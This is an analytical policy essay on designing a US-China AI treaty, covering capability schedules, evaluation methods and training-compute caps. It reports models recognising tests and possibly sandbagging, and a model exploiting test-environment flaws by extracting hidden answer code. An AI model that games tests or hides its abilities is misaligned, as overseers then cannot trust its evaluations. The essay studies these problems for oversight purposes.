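The two governments have already worked through a scheduling problem together in drug control. Until 2019, China controlled variants of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, one at a time. A chemist could alter the molecule and sell a new, legal drug before regulators had controlled the last one. China had listed 25 such substances by December 2018, when Xi told Trump in Buenos Aires that it would control the whole class. The rule took effect on 1 May 2019. It covers any compound that differs from fentanyl by specified substitutions, including compounds that nobody has made.

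An AI schedule that listed skills one by one would have the same weakness as the old Chinese list. If it named attacks on power stations and banks, it would not cover a model good at attacking hospitals. An entry for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in any well-protected system would cover all three kinds of attack.

After 2019, far less finished fentanyl reached the United States directly from China, but Chinese suppliers sold the ingredients to Mexican traffickers, who made the drug themselves. Similarly, an AI company barred from selling a dangerous model could instead sell the training method, or a set of the model's answers that a customer could use to train a copy. The schedule should treat both the same way it treats the model.

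China's class control on fentanyl also remained in Chinese law after China suspended counternarcotics cooperation in August 2022 to protest the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. If each country enacted an AI schedule in its own law, the schedule might survive a similar break for a while, though either government could repeal it.

### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A model's capabilities are less fixed than a chemical's identity. The same weights may fail a task when asked directly but succeed with a command line, a better prompt or more time to reason, and a little further training can change what the model can do again. Sarin, by contrast, is the same substance whoever holds it, and a competent laboratory can identify it from a trace. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes how chemical weapons inspectors rely on a network of designated laboratories, which keep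 their status by taking part in regular proficiency tests.

An entry in the schedule therefore has to classify a model together with the tools, computing budget and amount of further training that a user could plausibly add. It also has to account for the number of copies that the available chips can run at once, which is the nearest equivalent to the tonnes counted under a chemical treaty.

The fentanyl rule and part of Schedule 1 define classes of chemicals by structural resemblance, which has no good counterpart for AI models either. Two models with the same architecture can differ enormously in ability because one had more training. Descent is a better basis for a class. If a model falls under an entry, any model made by retraining it, or by training on its answers, could fall under the same entry until tests show otherwise. Without such a rule, a developer could change a few parameters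 and claim to have a new model.

### Specimen entries for automated AI research

The three entries below are an invented illustration. They do not come from any proposal.

Suppose the two governments jointly hold 80 unpublished AI research projects. Half take an experienced researcher about a week, and the other half about a month. People have completed all of them, so testers can compare the results of the AI system being tested with human results. Testers give the system the best tools its developer has. For the highest level, they also give it an older model, frozen at a known date, and ask it to improve that model with a fixed amount of computing power.

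| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Completes at least 20 of the 40 week-long projects without help | Completes at least 20 of the 40 month-long projects without help | In four weeks, improves the older model as much as human researchers did in six months |
| Further training | Report | Licence | Prohibited until both governments accept a safety case |
| Internal use | Report | Licence, with human approval of each large experiment | Prohibited until both governments accept a safety case, except for sealed tests |
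| Sale | No extra duty | Only with AI research use blocked | Prohibited until both governments accept a safety case |
| Release of weights | Licence | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The duties become stricter the more the system speeds up research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends the same pattern for a single national or international project, whose board would set red lines on how much authority automated researchers may have.

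In March, a hypothetical model called Heron completes 24 of the week-long projects and 9 of the month-long ones, which puts it at Level 1. Its developer reports the result, lets its engineers use the model and starts selling it.

In June the engineers write software that lets ten copies of Heron divide up a project, check one another's work and keep notes. The weights have not changed, but Heron now completes 21 of the month-long projects and moves to Level 2. The company must stop using Heron for AI research until it has a licence. It must also block customers from doing so, because they could write similar software themselves.

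The company objects that Heron is the same file it was in March, but the entry classifies a system together with its tools. The company's stronger objection is that a score of 21 is too close to the threshold of 20 to prove anything. If a system's true success rate is one half and the projects are independent, its score will have a standard deviation of √(40 × ½ × ½), or about 3.2 projects, so a system somewhat below the threshold could easily score 21 by luck. The schedule therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted developers to bear it, and on that principle Heron stays at Level 2 unless a larger test shows that it falls below the threshold.

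If the company had published Heron's weights in April, under a Level 1 licence, nobody could have recalled them after the June discovery. So before granting that licence, the regulators would have to estimate what Heron might do after other people had worked on it for a year. They could make this estimate by retraining it for research and giving it the best software available, then adding a margin for what they had missed.

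In September the company gets a licence to train Heron further, on condition that it tests a checkpoint every two weeks. In October a checkpoint passes the Level 3 test, and training stops until both governments accept a safety case.

This Level 3 test gives a result before the company has used the new system to improve its best model, which is an advantage over OpenAI's criterion for self-improvement, which requires several months of unusually fast progress. However, Heron was probably trained on papers describing what researchers discovered in those six months, so it may reproduce improvements that it could not have invented. The test would then overstate Heron's ability, which errs on the side of caution but would give the company a fair ground for appeal.

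### Which systems the schedule covers

**Internal use.** The duties should begin with the first checkpoint that reaches a level, even if the company never plans to sell the model. If the schedule applied only to sales, it could make matters worse, because a company barred from selling its best model could keep it and use it to build the next one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an otherwise critical response to Plan A, welcomes the plan's aim of limiting the gap between what company employees can use and what everyone else can. Internal use therefore needs its own duties. In the specimen, the company may do some things at Levels 2 and 3 that its customers may not, but only under a licence or in sealed tests.

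The schedule would have to cover military and intelligence systems, because a misaligned system is no safer when an army owns it, and a company could otherwise avoid the ceiling by moving its project under a defence contract. Negotiators will still be tempted to exempt these systems to get defence ministries to agree. *New AI safety treaty paper out* recommends a treaty that covers public and private developers and both civilian and military use. *International treaty for global compute caps*, a forum post, rejects an exemption for an international AI consortium on the grounds that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, so it does not matter who builds them. The same reasoning applies to militaries.

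The chemical treaty is a possible model for a compromise, because it restricts purposes without exempting armies. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a Malaysian government leaflet, lists the permitted purposes, which include military activities that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, and protection against chemical weapons. An AI schedule could likewise apply the same capability limits to everyone while letting each government keep secret what it does with the systems it is allowed to have. But intelligence agencies will resist foreign testers more than anyone else will, so the limits would be weakest for them.

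**Open-weight models.** Releasing weights needs the strictest rule because it cannot be undone. *Plan A* advises against publishing the weights of the most advanced models for two reasons, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. A secret project could use them to start a rapid cycle of AI-driven improvement, and anyone can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The plan may not depend on this ban, though, since a *Plan A* author replied to the critical post that the plan "would still work OK" without it.

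A ban would affect China more than the US, because Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights. However, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Beijing is already moving to keep its most capable models closed. He proposes that cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face host a foreign open model only after it passes a safety certification. That would reduce casual use but would not affect copies people had already downloaded. A better compromise is to allow the release of models that would remain well short of dangerous even after heavy retraining, as the specimen tries to do at Level 1.

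A schedule would also need a rule for existing models that exceed its limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy the weapons they had. Deleting a model is technically easy, but nobody can prove that no copy survives, and some models are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that, by mid-2025, had been trained with more computation than their draft agreement would allow for a new model. The draft would let people keep using these models but limit further training to a tenth of the computation allowed for a new one.

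That approach is sensible for models that exceed only a size limit, but it would be too lenient for one that had already reached a prohibited capability level. Astra, for example, has reached the top cyber level in OpenAI's own framework. A treaty that banned that level would have to either force OpenAI to withdraw a product on sale or exempt the most capable system in its category. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for limits below existing levels, listed the ships to be scrapped by name. The two governments could likewise list existing models by name and give each one a temporary licence with its own safeguards, a ban on releasing its weights, and a date by which its developer must submit a safety case or withdraw it.

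If the agreement exempted every model that existed on the day it was signed, developers would rush to finish training before then. The cut-off should therefore be the day the governments announce negotiations. A model still in training on that day would count as new.

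## How to tell whether a model has crossed a line

The testers in the Heron example gave a system 80 research projects and counted its successes. In a real evaluation, testers also have to decide how to select tasks, measure how long people need for them, get the model to do its best, score its attempts and judge what the score means outside the test. Any of these decisions can change whether a model crosses a threshold, even though the model has not changed.

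The best-documented measurement of this kind is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The length indicates the task's difficulty rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

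### Choosing the tasks and timing people

In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take longer than 30 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, testers know that it is at least that capable but not how much more it could do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A treaty limit of 24 hours would fall well inside that range. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

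Harder tasks help only until models can solve nearly all of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so the test can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger successor. A treaty would need a rule for replacing tasks before that happens, perhaps once any model completes half of the hardest ones. Testers would also have to run both the old and new sets for a time, because changing the tasks can change a model's score. When METR changed its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed.

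In March, METR (2026) examined how much its results depended on the choice of tasks. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, but inspectors from a rival government would be less trusting.

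The human times are uncertain too. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. But it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's own analysis found that a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is also very small and drawn from METR's own contacts.

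Two governments could afford to do better. Having three people attempt each of the 40 month-long projects in the Heron example would take ten person-years. That would cost a trivial amount compared with training a leading model, but the work would take months, so the parties would have to start timing people well before they needed the results.

### Getting the model to do its best

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives an agent its tools and manages what it remembers. METR first tries out different harnesses on a small, separate set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. If testers do this badly, they will underestimate what users can later get the model to do.

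The harness can affect a model's score more than anything else does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with that harness even when its reasoning setting was "none". The better results also cost less to produce.

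A limit of "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore put Astra on both sides of the line. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with an older model's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

A treaty entry must therefore cover the harness as well as the test. A capability ceiling concerns what a system can do, so the higher score should count, even though ARC Prize's use of the Standard harness is sensible for ranking companies on equal terms. Naming one harness permanently would not work, because developers keep improving theirs. The entry could require testers to run both a common harness and the developer's best one, within a stated budget, and use the higher score. Strands Agents, which makes such software, says that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from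 an official 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that testers should also try harnesses from outside the company, which may be better than the developer's.

No harness helps if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Models can sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found signs of this in a model's reasoning in 2 per cent of cases for an earlier version and 20.6 per cent for a later one. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one, because a model can hide an ability but cannot easily fake one.

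### Scoring the attempts

METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time *T* for a task, the model's estimated chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The pass mark makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success, but only a little over one hour at 80 per cent. Employers care more about the second figure. For a danger such as hacking, where a system may be able to try again unnoticed, even the 50 per cent standard may be too strict: a system that succeeds one time in ten has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts.

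A model could also drop below a treaty's limit on time horizon by getting better at easy tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Counting successes on a fixed set of projects avoids this problem.

Cheating causes a bigger one. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

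| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

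METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is reasonable in research, but under a treaty it would reward a developer whose model cheats, since every exploit would lower the model's score. Counting cheating as success would also be wrong, because finding an answer in a hidden file is little evidence that the model could work it out. Testers would do better to repair the flaw the model exploited and run the task again, with the stricter level applying until they finish. They should also record the exploit as evidence of hacking skill. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the entry has to specify the instructions as well as the scoring rule.

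### From a score to real ability

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas real work depends on context and judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow this gap in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

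Company data also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information, METR's update estimates that recent models such as Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks therefore greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. The first claim is persuasive. However, OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour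 tasks had doubled since March, so a test that raises the alarm too early may do so by only a year or two.

A benchmark can also miss a danger that shows up in use. Anthropic's own line is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said its models had not reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic's line falls in the middle of that range. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

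Outsiders could not easily see the acceleration because the strongest models were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed three of them between July and October. So for automated research, a treaty should combine test scores with measurements, taken inside the company, of how fast its models are improving and why.

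### How much margin to leave

A model can improve between tests, so the trigger for action has to sit below the level that the parties consider dangerous. If a capability doubles every *d* months and testers examine it every *t* months, it can grow between tests by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If a capability doubles every four months and models are tested every six, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. If the danger level is less than 2.8 times the trigger, a model that scores just below the trigger on one test could exceed the danger level before the next.

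Published estimates of the doubling time for task length range from 2.9 to about 7 months. METR's January data give 2.9 months for models released since 2024 and 4.3 months for those released since 2023. Faisal reports 3.6 months for the November update. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark and a language model's guesses at how long tasks take humans, gives about 5 months. METR's original paper gives a long-run figure of about 7 months. The table shows how much task length would grow between tests at each rate.

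| Doubling time | Test every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4.3 months | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 months | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The margin also has to cover delay and error. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and regulators need time to act on it. If this delay is *w* months and the model's true ability may be *m* times the measured value, then

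trigger = danger level / (*m* × 2^((*t* + *w*)/*d*)).

Suppose the parties regard a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, as dangerous. METR's confidence intervals often extend to a factor of two in each direction, so let *m* be 2. With a one-month delay and a four-month doubling time, testing every six months requires a trigger of about 24 hours. Testing every month would raise the trigger to about 57 hours. Developers would have a strong reason to accept frequent testing, because they could then build much more capable models at the same level of risk.

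These calculations assume that progress follows the trend, but recent progress has sometimes been faster. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 12, a factor of about 2.2, when a four-month doubling time would have predicted 1.5. Both measurements are noisy, but by early March Cotra considered her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon when it answers without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This was a larger miss, because the researchers had expected such models to exceed seven minutes by 2028. A treaty should therefore base its margin on the fastest recent jump, not the average, and require an extra test whenever a developer makes a major change to its methods.

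The formula works only for skills where doubling has a clear meaning. Nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be twice as persuasive or deceptive. For those skills, the parties would have to agree on levels of increasingly hard tasks and leave one full level between the trigger and the level they consider dangerous.

### Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

A lower trigger catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. If a false alarm does harm *F* and a missed danger does harm *M*, stopping a model is worthwhile once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that probability is 1 per cent. A permanent loss of control could be millions of times as harmful, and the rule would then stop almost every new model, which neither government would accept in a treaty.

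The solution is to make false alarms less disruptive. Crossing the trigger could lead first to a fuller test lasting a few weeks, during which the developer pauses training but keeps selling its existing models. Suppose that 2 of 100 checkpoints are dangerous, and that the first test flags both of them along with 20 harmless ones. If the fuller test then clears 18 of the 20, only two harmless checkpoints face a long halt. But the fuller test must be more accurate than the first, not just longer, or it may clear the dangerous ones too.

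Too many false alarms would also weaken the treaty. Regulators might ignore a real alarm after 50 false ones, and a government whose companies set off most of the alarms would suspect the other side of rigging the tests.

### Who would run the tests

Outside testers now work on terms set by the developers who invite them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol below the company's High level for self-improvement two weeks after METR reported that it could not measure the model robustly. METR had good access, including to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic showed METR far more but removed most of the reasoning behind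 the 80 per cent estimate from the public version.

A treaty could solve that problem by giving testers a legal right to report everything relevant to both governments. Finding enough testers would be harder. METR has about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and receives free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. It already cannot evaluate every notable model. Beijing would also be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's findings, and Washington would not accept a Chinese laboratory's.

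State institutes have legal powers and staff with security clearance, but each would be under pressure to go easy on its own country's companies. Joint teams would be more credible, but foreign testers with full access to a model could learn how it works, and a model's reasoning may reveal trade secrets.

In a workable compromise, the home country's institute would run the test with observers from the other side present. The observers would choose which sealed tasks to use and see the scores, but not the weights. Specialists from a neutral country, bound to secrecy, could read the model's reasoning to check for cheating. Each government would write half of the tasks and keep them secret until the day of the test. If a model did much better on its own government's half, the developer might have seen those tasks in advance. But Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40 per cent when METR removed the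 public tasks, apparently for innocent reasons, so a gap of that size should lead to a second test with new tasks before anyone makes an accusation.

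## Limits on training compute as a substitute for capability tests

Unlike a capability test, a limit on training compute can stop a dangerous run before it starts, because inspectors can calculate in advance how much compute the run will use. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the developer can use, and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, at realistic but optimistic efficiency, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Finishing the larger run in a month would take nearly 400 chips.

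Compute is also a fair guide to capability among models built in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. For models that share the same algorithms and data, they use the relation

capability = *k* ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. With their average *k* of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart, so a tenfold increase in compute alone is worth a little over a third of that gap.

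Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability when comparing models built in different ways. GPT-4.5, the product of a very large pretraining run, disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it scores slightly below o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

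### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft agreement does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans larger ones. It sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training new models and further training existing ones. This cap applies to each run, so a developer could argue that ten successive runs just under it are legal. Inspectors could refuse to approve them, but a cumulative limit would explicitly prohibit them.

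| Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins under MIRI's draft |
| 10²³ | MIRI's cap on post-training |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's cap on training |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU's AI Act |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (outside estimate) |
| About 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's Grok 4 (outside estimate) |

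Scher and colleagues set the cap below the compute used to train existing models because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They think a cap set too high would do far more harm than one set too low, and they also wanted a buffer against better algorithms. They describe 10²⁴ FLOP as slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. That understates how strict the cap is, since training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows.

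Under the draft, the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, unless either government objected. These exceptions matter because the number of operations used to train a model does not show whether it reads X-rays or plans cyberattacks.

Crossing the EU's training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), brings extra duties for the developer rather than a ban. A company could train a model with nearly ten times the compute MIRI would permit without reaching that threshold.

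### How better methods erode a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If these improvements multiply efficiency by *g* each year, a run at a fixed cap *C* after *n* years matches a run with today's methods of size

*C* × *g*ⁿ.

If a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP stays in place for three years and *g* is 3, the largest permitted run will then be equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That is more compute than GPT-4 used, and the resulting model would be better than GPT-4, which was trained with older methods. If *g* is 6, the equivalent is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly half the compute used to train Grok 4.

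MIRI's draft is already a year old. At either rate of algorithmic progress, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP today would match a run of 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of late 2025. The cap was low enough to exclude DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, which were trained at that scale.

Published estimates of *g* vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives about 2.1 for 2012 to 2023. An earlier paper led by Anson Ho gives 2.83, which MIRI's draft rounds to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The newer work by Ho and colleagues gives a central estimate of 6, but their results range from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they use to estimate *k*.

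Two informal estimates are higher still. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives about 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. The last column of the table shows how long they could do this before the cap fell from 10²⁴ to 10²².

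| Annual gain *g* | Estimate from | After three years, a 10²⁴ run matches | Years until the cap falls to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 2.0 |
| 20 | MIRI | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 |

A cap of 10²² FLOP would ban runs that 16 H100s can finish in about a week, and MIRI's draft would not require so few chips to be kept in monitored facilities. Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a *g* of 3, this makes a given capability nearly four times cheaper every year, so lowering the cap would help for only a few years. After that, the parties would have to track much smaller groups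 of chips, unless they had already lowered *g* by restricting research.

### Why the estimates differ and which one matters

Much of the disagreement is about what to count, and the lowest figures cover only pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements contribute a further factor of 3 a year. Multiplying that by 3 for pretraining gives a factor of 9 a year, close to the Epoch AI guess.

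MIRI's higher figure measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once some model has reached it. This catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can copy methods and train on the leading model's answers. A commenter on the full post thought the figure too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. The catch-up rate is still the relevant one for judging when a small company could reproduce a model that the treaty bans, but it probably overstates how quickly the best-equipped laboratory could reach new capabilities under the cap.

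The gains from better algorithms may also depend on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that most helped only slightly. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. They conclude that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not exploit such improvements or easily discover them.

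That would help a treaty, but there are two reasons for caution. The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs more than ten thousand times larger. Also, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is more than 70 times what the study takes as the typical budget for 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), so a developer under the cap could still use any improvement that helps at that scale.

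Better data is another source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the gains from updating the model design, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, to the gains from replacing a 2019 web dataset with a carefully filtered modern one. On the simplest reading, data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Inspectors who read only the training code would miss these gains, which is a good reason for MIRI's requirement that they also have access to the data.

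Because these estimates are so far apart, the parties should not permanently fix a single value of *g* in the treaty. A joint team could instead measure it each year by training a model with the best known methods and recording how much compute it needs to reach a fixed score. Scher and colleagues expect the monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to provide some of this information. But the measurements would lag behind sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate, so the cap needs a margin of at least that factor.

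Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. If either government refuses, the higher threshold returns. It would be safer for the treaty to schedule a yearly reduction that could be cancelled only if both governments agreed.

### What the count leaves out

**Reinforcement learning.** MIRI's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, but the same amount of compute can have very different effects at different stages of training. An estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates the move from conventional to reasoning models with a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the extra training for reasoning can need very little data or compute. This training also requires machines to exchange fewer updates,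 so a developer could more easily spread it across several sites. The treaty should state whether training compute includes the compute a model uses to generate practice attempts, since a developer could otherwise describe that part as ordinary use.

Distillation lets a developer train a small model on the outputs of a large one and keep much of its ability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that retained 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. If the same ratio held for a large model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the small one would need 6 × 10²³ and would fit under MIRI's cap. The ratio may be much less favourable for modern models, but it is still misleading to judge a distilled model's ability without counting the compute used to train the large one.

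The parties could count a teacher model's compute toward its student's total, but the rule would have to apply only when a developer deliberately collects a stronger model's outputs for training. Without that limit, almost every new model would exceed the cap, because the web now contains a great deal of text written by large models.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation during use could make a model trained below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, however, so if a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the usual compute, most of it might be wasted. The paper suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models with post-training that lets them benefit from long reasoning.

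*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every compute regime it examined bases its obligations on training, not use. MIRI's draft has the same weakness by design, because it aims to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model already able to cause a catastrophe would also need controls on its use.

### Adding the training method

CHARTS, the 2023 proposal, would fill part of this gap by treating reinforcement learning as a risk factor alongside the size of the training run. This makes sense because rewarding a model for results may teach it goals its developers did not intend.

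Developers now use reinforcement learning on nearly all leading models, so a rule based only on whether it was used would distinguish few of them. A workable rule would have to specify how much reinforcement learning is allowed, and of what kind. The parties might, for instance, allow 10²⁴ FLOP in total but only 10²² for reinforcement learning on computer tasks that last many hours. This would restrict training for long autonomous work while still allowing developers to train a model to answer questions politely. However, inspectors would have to classify tasks as well as count operations, and developers would dispute the classifications.

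### Whether AI has an equivalent of naval tonnage

*AI Dialogue with China*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, argues against any binding agreement on the ground that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The Washington Naval Treaty could limit battleships by weight, but R Street considers it nearly impossible to measure a model's capability by counting its parameters.

Parameter count is a poor measure of capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MIRI's draft instead counts training operations, which track capability much more closely over a short period. Training compute is less reliable over longer periods. Epoch AI points out that these two models used the same amount of it, about five years apart.

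Tonnage was itself an imperfect measure. Two ships of equal weight could differ in speed, armour and guns, so the naval treaty also limited the calibre of guns, much as CHARTS adds the training method to the size of the run. The naval limits could stay fixed for a decade, but a compute limit fixed for that long would be useless because a given amount of training compute becomes three to six times as powerful every year, much faster than a ton of battleship did.

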